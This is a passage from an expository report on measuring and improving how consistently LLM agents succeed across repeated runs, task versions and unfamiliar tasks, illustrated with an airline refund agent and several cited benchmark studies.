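To remove randomness from the agent, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used temperature 0 with batch-invariant calculations. In a further condition, they also had the model write a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, and made every run follow it. They tested three small open models, with these results for pass^1 (the same as pass@1) and pass^3:

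| Model | Normal sampling | Deterministic decoding | Deterministic decoding and fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% / 22.2% | 29.3% / 16.6% | 31.3% / 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% / 12.5% | 25.9% / 18.0% | 26.2% / 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% / 15.2% | 29.0% / 20.5% | 26.4% / 16.9% |

Deterministic decoding helped OpenCUA and UI-TARS but hurt Qwen, and all three remained inconsistent. With identical input on every run, pass^3 would have equalled pass^1, but it was 8 to 13 points lower. Something other than sampling must have varied, probably the screenshots, since a clock or a slow-loading window can differ between runs.

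Fixing the plan brought Qwen almost back to its normal level, but UI-TARS lost most of what it had gained. A plan written before the first action may be a bad one, and every run then has to follow it. (The reported McNemar count for UI-TARS with a fixed plan is a net gain of 14 tasks, but the rise in pass^3 amounts to only about six of the 361 tasks.)

The researchers tested the effect of the environment on three stronger models by altering the desktop. They compared three runs on the normal desktop with a set of three in which one run used the normal desktop and the other two each used a different altered version. The changes were to the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, time zone and dock position. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, GPT-5's from 45.4% to 41.6%, and Kimi K2.5's from 35.7% to 35.5%. Only Claude's decline was statistically significant. Because each altered desktop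 combined several changes, the researchers couldn't tell which changes mattered.

### Clearer instructions and better plans

One OSWorld task is to add a note saying "APP" to a slide. An agent might reasonably attach a comment, but the grading program checks for the text in the speaker notes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to remove such ambiguities by having GPT-5 read each task's grading code and add the missing details to the instruction. They corrected 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions by hand, because 20 had made the task impossible and five had made it trivial.

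In another experiment, they kept the original instructions but allowed up to five retries after a failure. In one version the agent was told only that it had failed, and in the other it was also told what was wrong. The table gives pass^3 for these experiments and for the tests of plans described below.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
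| Clarified instruction | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Original, retries without feedback | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Original, retries with feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified, plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| Clarified, plan revised again | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Clarification raised GPT-5's pass^3 by 12 points. Part of that rise came from succeeding more often on single runs, but GPT-5 also became more repeatable. After one success on a task, the chance that two more runs would also succeed (pass^3 divided by pass^1) rose from 79% to 85%. For Claude it rose from 87% to 92%, while for Kimi it changed little, from 70% to 69%.

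These gains probably overstate how much ordinary ambiguity matters, because the clarified instructions contained information from the grader. One gave the exact web address of a researcher's profile that the agent previously had to find. Another asked for three addresses instead of the user's five, to match a mistake in the grading program. The agent went from failing every run of both tasks to passing every run, which raises pass^3 but doesn't explain why runs differ. An airline can test for ambiguity more directly by asking two experienced employees what a disputed request requires. If they disagree, the agent's runs may differ for the same reason.

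Retries with feedback worked better than retries without it, by 7.5 points for GPT-5, 3.8 for Claude and 13.8 for Kimi. Both conditions allowed the same number of retries, so this difference measures the value of the information. However, the simulated user that gave the feedback knew what the grader checked. In one case it named the exact system setting that Claude had to change, which few real users could do.

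To test plans, the researchers started with the clarified instructions. A language model compared successful and failed runs, then wrote advice and a plan for the next runs of the same task. GPT-5 improved over two rounds. Kimi improved in the first and slipped slightly in the second. Claude got worse in the first and nearly recovered in the second. The researchers suspect that Claude often used code to change things that didn't appear in the screenshots, so the comparison missed them.

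Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that variation in plans is a key cause of unreliability. The evidence is mixed, since better plans clearly helped only GPT-5 and, to a lesser extent, Kimi. These plans may have supplied missing knowledge as well as making the agent's choices more stable. The experiment labelled earlier runs using the correct results and tested the plans on the same tasks, so it doesn't show that the method would help with new requests.

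### Where the runs of a document-search agent diverged

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, examined the records of an agent already in use to find out why its runs varied. The agent answers questions about software products by searching their documentation. It decides what to search for, how many searches to run at once and when to stop. The researchers asked it 739 questions ten times each, with the same model, tools, documents and settings, and checked whether each run retrieved a particular page known to contain the answer.

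The agent found that page in 61.5% of runs. It found the page at least once for 69.4% of questions and every time for 50.9%, so for 18.5% of questions it found the page in only some runs. It never found the page for the remaining 30.6%, where reducing variation alone wouldn't help.

Gupta and colleagues then compared the answers. Ten runs make 45 pairs per question, or 33,255 pairs in total. A language model judged that 8,092 of them, about 24%, gave answers that weren't equivalent. The researchers assigned each of these pairs to the first stage at which the two runs differed:

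| First difference between the runs | Share of pairs with different answers |
|---|---|
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Searches | 43.9% |
| Reasoning before or after a search | 17.0% |
| Number of steps | 12.2% |
| Final answer only | 18.0% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The number of simultaneous searches in the first round accounted for 20.1% of the pairs by itself. For example, when someone asked about a product's reporting features, the agent started with four searches in one run and three in another.

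Gupta and colleagues conclude that planning the searches is the main cause of inconsistency. But they excluded pairs with equivalent answers before comparing the paths within each pair. If those pairs also started with different numbers of searches about 20% of the time, the airline couldn't use the number of searches to predict which answers will differ. Assigning each pair to its earliest difference can also hide the real cause, because a harmless extra search at the start is counted instead of a serious mistake later. The percentages also depend on fixed thresholds for how similar two searches or pieces of reasoning must be, and the researchers didn't test other values. Fixing the number of first-round searches and running the questions again would test their conclusion directly, but they leave that to future work.

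The pairs that differed only in the final answer need a separate explanation, because fixing the search plan wouldn't prevent those differences. A language model classed 185 of these 1,454 pairs as factually contradictory. In one pair, the agent told one user that "production sandboxes", a type of test environment, could not be reset, and told another that they could.

The study also included a simpler program that searched once before answering. It found the right page about as often as the agent, in 61.8% of runs. The agent's answers scored much higher for completeness (97.0% against 74.4%), but the retrieved documents supported a smaller share of its claims (82.9% against 95.7%). Gupta and colleagues don't report how often the simpler program found the page on every run, so the comparison doesn't show whether the agent's freedom to plan its searches made it less repeatable.

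### From symptom to next test

For its own agent, the airline can begin with the symptom it sees in the records and test the likeliest cause first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives identical text but replies differently, except when runs share a seed | Token sampling | Repeat that one call many times at the normal temperature and count how often each action comes up |
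| Replies differ even at temperature 0 with identical text | Batching, caching or a change of hardware | Use batch-invariant calculations with the cache off, then restore the normal settings one at a time |
| Each server repeats its own output, but two servers disagree | Different number formats or hardware | Run both with the same format and hardware |
| Output depends on what the server handled earlier | Cache contents | Restore the same cache contents before each run, and check the count of reused tokens |
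| The first difference is in a tool result or screenshot | Environment | Replay the recorded result, or restore a copy of the database |
| Runs pursue different goals, each a reasonable reading of the request | Unclear instructions | Clarify the request without giving away the answer, then compare the same tasks with a paired test |
| Runs pursue the same goal by different routes, and one route fails more often | Choice of plan | Assign each route to new runs at random and compare their success rates |
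| Runs find the same documents but state different facts | Writing of the final answer | Give the model the same documents repeatedly and check each claim against them |
| Every run fails in the same way | Missing ability, wrong instructions or a faulty grader | Check the grader by hand, then try the task with clearer instructions or a stronger model |

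## Testing familiar and unfamiliar tasks in one design

An airline that knows why its agent's runs differ may want to make them more alike, perhaps by giving the agent a fixed order of steps. It first needs to find out whether this would make the agent worse at unfamiliar requests. That requires measuring both repeatability and success on unfamiliar tasks in the same agent, under the same conditions.

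Many tests either repeat familiar tasks or try unfamiliar ones only once. If the airline repeats 50 routine refund requests ten times each, an agent that follows one procedure will probably score best, because none of the requests require a different one. If the airline tries 500 new requests once each, it learns only how many the agent solved on a single attempt. A score of 60% could come from an agent that solves the same requests every time, one whose results vary from run to run, or anything in between.

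### Crossing tasks, versions and runs

A fuller test varies three things:

- Tasks: half are routine for the agent and half are unfamiliar.
- Versions: each task appears in its original form and in several altered forms that have the same right result.
- Runs: the agent attempts each version several times from the same starting state.

The design is "crossed" because every agent attempts every version of every task equally often. With 40 routine tasks, 40 unfamiliar ones, four versions of each and five runs per version, each agent completes 1,600 runs.

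Comparing repeated runs of the same version of a task shows how much the agent varies when nothing has changed. Comparing different versions of that task shows how much the wording or data format matters. The gap in performance between routine and unfamiliar tasks shows how well the agent generalises.

### Choosing the unfamiliar tasks

Zhang and colleagues suggest placing tasks in a hierarchy of domains, subdomains and specific tasks, so that developers can state exactly where an agent works. They would take the upper levels from an official industry classification. For the lower levels, they point to Mind2Web, a web benchmark that sorts tasks by the user's intent (booking), the object (a flight) and the conditions (dates or preferences).

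The airline can use such a hierarchy to choose tasks at different distances from the agent's usual work. A refund for two members of a group changes only the conditions. A refund for a seat upgrade changes the object, and a complaint about lost luggage changes the intent. Reporting results separately for each distance would show where performance starts to fall.

A task that is new to the airline may still be familiar to the model from its training data. This is less likely for tasks that staff write themselves, with rules the airline has never published, than for tasks from a public benchmark.

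Unfamiliar tasks may also be harder. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, cite success rates of about 77% for leading models on SWE-bench in February 2026, compared with 36% on a version whose makers keep updating it with new problems. The gap could be due to the models' familiarity with the older problems or to the new problems being harder.

Developers who train their own agents can remove this ambiguity by training one copy of a model on refunds and another on luggage claims, then testing both copies on both sets of tasks. Each set is then routine for one copy and unfamiliar to the other, so any difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out. Xi and colleagues used this structure when they trained agents in one of five environments and tested them in all five, but they reported average scores. An airline that rents its model can't do this,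 but it can choose routine and unfamiliar tasks that take experienced staff about the same time.

### Altering a task without changing the answer

Raj and colleagues altered instructions by paraphrasing them, translating them into another language and back, or adding irrelevant text. They also altered the environment, for example by reordering the columns of a database, changing its date format or adding decoy tools.

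A small change in wording can change the correct result. If a customer writes "I've fallen ill" and a paraphrase changes this to "I can't travel", the insurance may no longer cover the cancellation. An agent that refunds the first customer and asks the second for a reason is right both times. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore requires all versions to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. The airline should also run a known correct solution on each altered version and confirm that it still passes.

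Changing the answer format can still be useful as a separate test. Raj and colleagues asked an agent based on Kimi-K2 to write its function calls in XML instead of JSON. Its success rate fell to 0.1% because it left out brackets and wrote tags that didn't match, although the same calls succeeded in JSON.

Researchers disagree about which alterations cause the most trouble. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well with reordered fields, new date formats and failed tool calls, but differed widely in handling reworded instructions. Raj and colleagues found that repeated results were mostly consistent under rewording, with scores between 0.75 and 0.90, and less consistent when the environment changed.

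The size of the changes may explain the conflict. Rabanser and colleagues renamed things the agent could still see. In their other severe test, Raj and colleagues removed a software problem from the instruction and made the agent fetch it from a simulated issue tracker. The Kimi-K2 agent's success rate fell to 25%, though with a standard error of 16.5 percentage points. Its mix of actions stayed similar (0.93), but the order of those actions changed much more (0.55).

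The studies also measure different things. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on altered versions of tasks by accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1. If a change in wording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, it still gets a perfect score of 1, even though customers would see different results on 20 tasks.

Raj and colleagues also varied how strongly they altered the tasks in 50 SWE-bench problems. Accuracy declined gradually as they paraphrased an instruction three, six and then ten times in succession. They say the meaning survived every round but acknowledge that paraphrases can subtly shift a task. A gradual loss of meaning would produce the same decline. Adding more unused code to the files had no such steady effect.

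Their test for paths separates the effect of an alteration from ordinary variation between runs. If S is the average similarity of two runs, the effect is

S(original, original) + S(altered, altered) − 2 × S(original, altered).

If similarity is 0.8 among runs of the original, among runs of the altered version, and in mixed pairs, the effect is zero, because the agent varies between runs but the alteration adds no further variation. If similarity in mixed pairs is only 0.6, the effect is 0.4. The matching test for outcomes is much less informative, because it checks whether the agent is perfectly consistent, and a single disagreement shows that it isn't.

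### When the answer key is wrong

Comparing versions or runs doesn't help if the grader marks correct work as wrong. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked τ-bench by hand and corrected the answers to 24 of its 50 airline tasks. They also judged that 31 of the 50 instructions left out necessary details, such as which of a customer's two credit cards to charge.

In one task, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it. The airline's policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the answer key required a $150 certificate. An agent that follows the policy fails this task on every run. In another, a new booking could include either no checked bags or three free ones, but the key accepted only a booking with none.

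The bag task is especially unfair to a flexible agent because the faulty key makes harmless variation look like unreliability. Suppose an agent chooses each of the two valid bookings half the time. It is right on every run, but its measured pass@1 is 50% and its measured pass^5 is about 3%. An agent that always books without bags gets 100% on both. In five of the 24 corrected tasks, the old key accepted only one of several valid solutions.

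Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on the original and corrected benchmarks, three times each:

| | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first after Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answers and clarified the instructions. Some of the improvement comes from the instructions. The corrections also need checking. In one new answer, the agent cancels a booking because the customer says that someone approved it by phone, and another reviewer might reject that answer.

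Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 tasks instead of correcting them. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for all 50 tasks lists 13 agents, whose accuracy averages 44%. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the remaining 26, the average is 62%. Average outcome consistency, however, is 0.52 on both. (These averages are new calculations from the published scores.)

Removing the faulty tasks barely changed average consistency, because such tasks can distort it in opposite directions. Results agree when no correct run can match the answer key, since every run fails, but correct runs disagree when the key accepts only one of two valid results. The average can therefore look accurate while the scores for single tasks are wrong. Removing the tasks had a clearer effect on how well agents' stated confidence matched their results, because a confident, correct agent looks overconfident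 when the key marks it wrong.

Flawed tasks most distort measures that require success on every attempt, such as pass^5. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, estimate that errors and ambiguities in the airline tasks made leading agents' pass^5 look nearly 50% too low.

An airline can catch many such faults before testing any agent by giving the grader the reference solution, some valid alternatives and some deliberately wrong attempts. *Veritas* (2026) took this approach with Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. It ran the reference solutions for 66 tasks, and 22 failed their own tests in the study's environment. It then tried 133 altered solutions on 33 of the tasks. The official tests accepted 44, but ten of those did not meet every requirement of the task.

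After the test, someone should read the records of tasks that an otherwise strong agent always failed, and of tasks where similar runs got different marks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who cancelled two reservations and asked what her other flights cost. The agent made the right changes and correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708. The grader failed it because the answer key required the number 1628, so repeating the task would have produced the same wrong mark.

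### Splitting the variance three ways

With a sound grader, the airline can work out where the variation in its results comes from. The two agents at 60% each have a total variance of 0.24. The fixed agent's variance is all between tasks, while the chancy agent's is all between runs of the same task.

Testing altered versions of each request reveals a third case. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of the wordings of every request and always gives the same result for the same wording. Its success rate is again 60% and its total variance 0.24, but all of this variance lies between versions. If the airline repeats identical messages, this agent looks as steady as the fixed agent, but customers, who all write differently, find it as unpredictable as the chancy agent.

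For the general case, let p be the chance of success on one version of a task, and ρ the average of p over all versions of that task. If μ is the overall success rate, then

μ(1 − μ) = variance of ρ between tasks + average variance of p between versions of a task + average of p(1 − p).

The three terms are the variance components for tasks, versions and runs.

The airline observes only success counts, which depend partly on luck, so its estimates have to allow for that. If a version has c successes in n runs, its estimated run variance is c(n − c)/(n(n − 1)). The average over all versions is the run component, V_run. The version component, V_version, is the variance of observed success rates between versions of the same task, averaged over tasks, minus V_run/n. With m versions per task, the task component is the variance of observed success rates between tasks, minus both V_version/m and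 V_run/(mn).

These subtractions matter when there are few runs. With five runs per version, the chancy agent's success rate would have a variance across versions of about 0.24/5, or 0.048, even though the wording has no effect on the agent. Without the subtraction, the airline would wrongly attribute this variance to the wording.

The method comes from generalisability theory, which educational researchers developed to measure how much a score depends on the particular questions and examiners. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that rate the writing of language learners, with runs nested inside each combination of prompt and model. The paper distinguishes a sample from a larger set, such as five of the many possible paraphrases, from a fixed choice that a researcher wants to study for its own sake. In the airline's test, paraphrases belong in the version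 component, while a switch to XML should have its own line in the results.

### What variance studies of agents have found

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied generalisability theory to 22 agent benchmarks. They used a mixed model, which treats the log-odds of success as a sum of contributions from the task, the model, the scaffold and their combinations. They wanted to know how well a benchmark's ranking of models would hold up elsewhere. For t tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking is

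V_model / (V_model + V_model×task/t + V_model×scaffold/s + V_rest/(ts)).

V_model is the lasting difference between models. The next two terms measure how much a model's advantage depends on the task and on the scaffold, and the last term contains everything else. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by t, so a model's dependence on the scaffold limits how high reliability can rise. Hardy and colleagues found that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would add at most about 0.10 to reliability. On one web benchmark, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

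Complete systems, each with a fixed model and scaffold, were much easier to rank, with reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994. This helps an airline that will deploy the same system it tests. But the ceiling also applies to altered versions of tasks, because a thousand tasks all paraphrased by the same program can't show how an agent will cope with other kinds of change.

The leaderboards in the study rarely included repeated runs, so Hardy and colleagues couldn't separate variation between runs from other variation. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question, which let them make that separation. They report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of total variance that lies between tasks. It would be 1 for the fixed agent and 0 for the chancy one.

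Mustahsan and colleagues treat a higher ICC as a sign of consistency and conclude that GPT-5 was far more consistent than GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest questions. But the ICC also rises when tasks differ more from one another. The run component can be calculated from their published figures, and it leads to a different conclusion. The last two columns are new calculations.

| Questions and model (both with web search) | Success rate | ICC | Variance between runs | Chance that two runs disagree |
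|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 3, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.044 | 9% |
| GAIA level 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.094 | 19% |
| FRAMES, GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 0.063 | 13% |
| FRAMES, GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 0.089 | 18% |

On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5's ICC was twice GPT-4o's, but its results varied more than twice as much between runs. GPT-4o was steadier because it nearly always failed. On GAIA's easiest questions, the run component fell from 0.078 to 0.054.

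The result for FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several documents, is better evidence that a more capable model can be less repeatable. GPT-5's success rate was further from 50% than GPT-4o's, which would normally reduce variation, but its results differed between runs more often. But the test had only 50 questions and counted any run longer than 120 seconds as a failure, so some of the variation may reflect speed. GPT-5's ICC was higher than GPT-4o's on the hardest GAIA questions and lower on FRAMES, although its results varied more between runs on both. The ICC alone doesn't show this, so a report should also give its variance components.

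### Three invented agents

The following numbers are invented to show how the airline would read its results. They represent true success rates, not estimates from a small test.

- The scripted agent follows one procedure and always gives the same result for the same text. It succeeds on every wording of 80% of the routine tasks and on half the wordings of the other 20%. Of the unfamiliar tasks, it handles every wording of 10%, half the wordings of 20% and none of the rest.
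- The free agent chooses its own steps, and wording makes no difference to it. It always succeeds on 60% of the routine tasks and has an 80% chance on each run of the others. Of the unfamiliar tasks, it always solves 30%, has a 60% chance on each run of another 50% and never solves the rest.
- The mixed agent looks for information however it likes but must pass fixed checks before it moves money. It always succeeds on 90% of the routine tasks and has a 60% chance on each run of the others. Of the unfamiliar tasks, it always solves 50%, has a 50% chance on each run of another 20% and never solves the rest.

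| | Scripted | Free | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks: pass@1 | 90% | 92% | 96% |
| Routine tasks: pass^5, same wording | 90% | 73% | 91% |
| Routine tasks: pass^5, five different wordings | 81% | 73% | 91% |
| Unfamiliar tasks: pass@1 | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Unfamiliar tasks: pass^5, same wording | 20% | 34% | 51% |
| Unfamiliar tasks: pass^5, five different wordings | 11% | 34% | 51% |

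Replacing the scripted agent with the free one raises success on unfamiliar tasks from 20% to 60% but lowers pass^5 on routine tasks from 90% to 73%. An airline that looked only at single runs would miss the drop in reliability, because the free agent has the higher pass@1 on both kinds of task. If it tested only routine tasks, even with repeated runs, it would keep the scripted agent without learning that the free one does better on unfamiliar tasks.

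If the airline values success on all five runs of the same text, the scripted agent does better until unfamiliar requests make up about 55% of the total. If the five runs come from customers who word the request differently, the free agent does better once that share passes about 24%.

The mixed agent avoids the trade-off between generalisation and reliability. It matches the free agent's pass@1 on unfamiliar tasks and the scripted agent's pass^5 on routine ones, and it equals or beats both agents on every other row. Its one-point lead over the scripted agent would be too small to be meaningful in a test of 40 routine tasks, but the airline only needs to know that the two are about equally repeatable. If the mixed agent had scored 82% for pass^5 on routine tasks and 40% for pass@1 on unfamiliar ones, it would have been a compromise between the other two.

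The variance components show how the free and mixed agents differ on unfamiliar tasks, where their averages are the same:

| Unfamiliar tasks | Between tasks | Between versions | Between runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Free agent | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Mixed agent | 0.19 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

Most of the mixed agent's variance is between tasks, so the airline is more likely to find out which requests to send to staff. The scripted agent has no variance between runs, but it does have variance between versions, so customers would still get different results for the same request.

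### Consistency across different tasks

*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* instead examines whether an agent works in a similar way on different tasks. It describes each of 9,191 software engineering runs by 12 features, such as the number of steps, the share of steps spent editing files and the frequency of errors. The study trained a program to predict success from these features, then calculated how much each feature contributed to each prediction and compared these contributions between runs. A score near 1 means that similar features drove the predictions.

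Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.83 across tasks and 0.81 across repeated attempts at the same task. An agent based on the largest Llama model in the study scored 0.07 across tasks and 0.35 across repeated attempts. The study describes such agents as reproducible within a task but lacking a stable strategy across tasks.

A low score across tasks isn't necessarily a fault. An agent that recognises what each task needs should search files in one case and run tests in another, so it could score low across tasks and high within them. An agent that fails every task in the same way could score high on both. Only success on unfamiliar tasks would show whether an agent benefited from varying its approach.

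The gap between the models may also come from the method. When the study compared the 12 features directly, instead of their contributions to the predictions, the six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the Claude and GPT models no longer stood apart from the Llama ones. The Llama agents also shared a scaffold, so the scaffold could explain part of the gap. The prediction program ranked a successful run above a failed one only 69% of the time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

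### Finding out whether freedom causes the trade-off

The three invented agents might differ in their models, tools and instructions, so their scores can't show that freedom to choose steps causes the trade-off. A better experiment changes only whether the agent plans for itself or must follow a plan written in advance. The agent attempts the full set of tasks under both conditions.

If the agent's freedom to choose its own plan causes both its broader generalisation and its lower reliability, the compulsory plan should raise pass^5 on routine tasks and lower success on unfamiliar ones. If the plan makes routine work more repeatable without affecting unfamiliar tasks, the airline can require it. The fixed-plan experiments on OSWorld did not separate familiar tasks from unfamiliar ones, so they can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

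A compulsory plan informs the agent as well as restricting it, so the experiment needs a third condition in which the agent receives the same plan as optional advice. If the advice helps as much as the compulsory plan, the benefit comes from the plan's content, and the airline has no reason to restrict the agent.

Developers who train their own models can also test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. If training makes an agent more repeatable but less able to handle a broad range of tasks, pass^5 on routine tasks should keep rising while success on unfamiliar tasks levels off or falls. Yue and colleagues partly found this pattern when they compared practised and new mathematics problems, but they measured pass@1 and pass@256 rather than success on every run. Developers could test whether the range of tasks or just the amount of training is responsible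 by training two copies from the same starting point for the same length of time, one on a narrow set of tasks and the other on a broad set.

Both experiments are complicated by changes in the success rate, because such a change is enough to alter how often runs disagree. One remedy is to compare tasks on which both conditions have similar success rates. The experimenter should use half the runs to choose those tasks and the other half to measure the variation. Otherwise, tasks that match only by luck will bias the result.

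### What the test costs and what it misses

Testing three agents on the full design would take 4,800 runs. Hardy and colleagues put the cost of the nine benchmarks in their main dataset at more than $47,000, and estimate that a more balanced selection of tasks would rank models about as reliably for $19,000. Those savings don't apply directly to this design because their data contained few repeated runs.

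The airline can cut runs more safely than tasks, but it needs at least two runs of each version to split the variance. With only one, it can't distinguish a difference between versions from luck. The design is also unlikely to catch rare errors that affect only one request. If such an error happens once in 500 attempts, the 20 runs of that request have about a 4% chance of revealing it, however many other tasks the design includes.

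The run component also includes any variation in the environment or the grader. A language model acting as grader, for example, may give the same reply different marks. The airline can measure the grader's share by having the grader mark the same saved replies several times. Paraphrases written by a language model may be tidier than real messages, which contain misspellings, missing booking numbers and two questions at once. If the airline has enough old customer messages, they make better altered versions, with personal details removed.

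Unfamiliar tasks become familiar once developers have studied an agent's failures on them and changed its instructions or training, because the agent has then been built partly for those tasks. The airline therefore needs to hold back a fresh set for each round of changes.

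## Changing the balance and deciding whether to deploy

After testing its refund agent on routine and unfamiliar requests, the airline can try to make the agent's runs more alike and then decide how much work to give it. The cheapest remedies change only the agent's instructions or settings, while the most expensive ones run every request several times. Few studies of these remedies test familiar and unfamiliar tasks separately, so the airline should repeat its own test before and after each change.

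### Instructions and settings

Clearer instructions help when the agent interprets the same request differently from run to run. On OSWorld, clarification raised GPT-5's pass^3 by 12 points, although the clarified instructions revealed some details from the grader. The effect on unfamiliar requests depends on what the new text specifies. "Check for insurance before refusing a refund" applies to any refund, including kinds the airline did not foresee. "Open the reservation, read the insurance field, then reply" assumes one passenger with one policy and could mislead the agent when five people share a booking.

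An agent may also break a clear rule. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared several systems on 1,000 trip-planning tasks. An ordinary agent repeated a restaurant 156 times despite being told not to, and a more elaborate multi-agent system did so 20 times. When a program removed each used restaurant from the list of choices, there were no repeats.

Lowering the temperature is easy to try. Mehta ran 20 questions five times each at different temperatures. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the average number of distinct paths from 3.3 to 2.3 for Llama 3.1 70B, from 2.2 to 1.0 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 1.7 to 1.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 1.6 to 1.4 for GPT-5. No model's accuracy changed by more than two points.

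Other agents do worse at low temperatures. The coding agent DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points at temperature 0 in the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) tested two models at temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15. One did best between about 0.85 and 1.0, and the other did best at 0.55. The airline therefore has to try a few settings on its own requests.

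Anyone changing the temperature should also check that the change has an effect. According to DeepSeek's documentation, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), the company's reasoning model ignores the temperature setting without returning an error. Mehta found that Gemini 3 Pro took identical paths in more than 99% of runs at temperature 0.7 until a second sampling setting was also changed.

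None of these tests measures how much a low temperature reduces performance on unfamiliar tasks. The reduction is probably greatest when the airline relies on retries, because a low temperature makes a second attempt more likely to follow the path that just failed.

### Reusing a plan that worked

The airline can save the plan from a successful run and give it to the agent when a similar request arrives. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) describes a system that adapts stored plans to new requests. Across five sets of tasks, the system cut costs by about 50% and waiting time by 27%, and kept 96.6% of the best accuracy. These figures don't measure repeatability. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured it on OSWorld and found that plans drawn from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 but not Claude Sonnet 4.6.

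Developers can restrict an agent further by having it replay a recorded procedure exactly. *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) rates agents without recordings as high on generalisation but low on efficiency and accuracy. Those two weaknesses are the usual argument for recording procedures that work.

The agent may match an unfamiliar request to the wrong stored plan. A customer who cancels because her father has died may write much the same message as one who has fallen ill, but the insurance may require different documents. An agent that follows the wrong plan will get this wrong on every run, when without a stored plan it might have done so on only some. The airline can limit these errors by saving only plans whose results it has checked, deleting them when a rule or tool changes, and letting the agent abandon a plan that doesn't fit.

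### Fixed code for routine steps

The airline may not need an agent for some work. Companies have long automated office tasks with scripts that click, copy and type in a fixed order. Two studies compared such scripts with LLM agents.

Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, had a script and an agent collect breast-scan reports from a real laboratory's website. Each processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

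| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions about which reports to download | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Reports missed, first round | 0 of 71 | 5 of 71 |
| Reports missed, second round | 0 of 71 | 0 of 71 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.03 | $0.19 |

The script was faster, cheaper and steadier. But the website's layout didn't change during the study, so the agent had no chance to show that it could adapt, and it used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model. (The paper also reports that the agent collected every expected report for every registered patient, which contradicts the five it missed.)

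Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025), in *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, compared a script with an LLM agent on three office tasks. The script, built with the commercial automation program UiPath, succeeded in all ten runs of each task. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded in nine of ten runs at watching a share price and six of ten at copying data from invoices. It failed its only attempt at filling in a web form because the software froze. With so few runs, the differences in success rate weren't statistically significant. The agent was much quicker to set up, taking about 15 minutes for the invoice task compared with four hours for the script, although the developer spent part of those four hours learning the tool and fixing mistakes.

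The form's layout changed every round, and the script still succeeded every time. A script can therefore handle the kinds of change its developer expects, but not a request that nobody planned for.

Messy text is harder to script. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of extracting data from 5,680 invoices with varied layouts and poor scans. Fixed text-matching rules got 20.3% of the key fields right. A program that ran in a fixed order but called a language model to read each field got 80.0%, the same as a language model working without the program.

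The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.5 write one program for each of 400 simpler tasks. These programs gave identical output every time, whereas the model's output was 95% reproducible when it handled each request directly at temperature 0. Writing a program used as many tokens as about 17 direct requests, so it saves tokens on tasks repeated more often than that. Sixteen of the 400 programs were wrong, but a test against known answers caught them before use.

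Trooskens and colleagues suggest using a script when every step has a well-defined answer, a script that calls a model when the order of steps is known but some steps need understanding, and an agent when the system has to discover the procedure itself. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) similarly separates steps that must run exactly as specified, such as loops, branches and error handling, from steps that require judgement or language. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), many established commercial automation platforms already support such mixtures by offering steps that call an LLM agent, for example to draft a reply or pass a message to the right employee.

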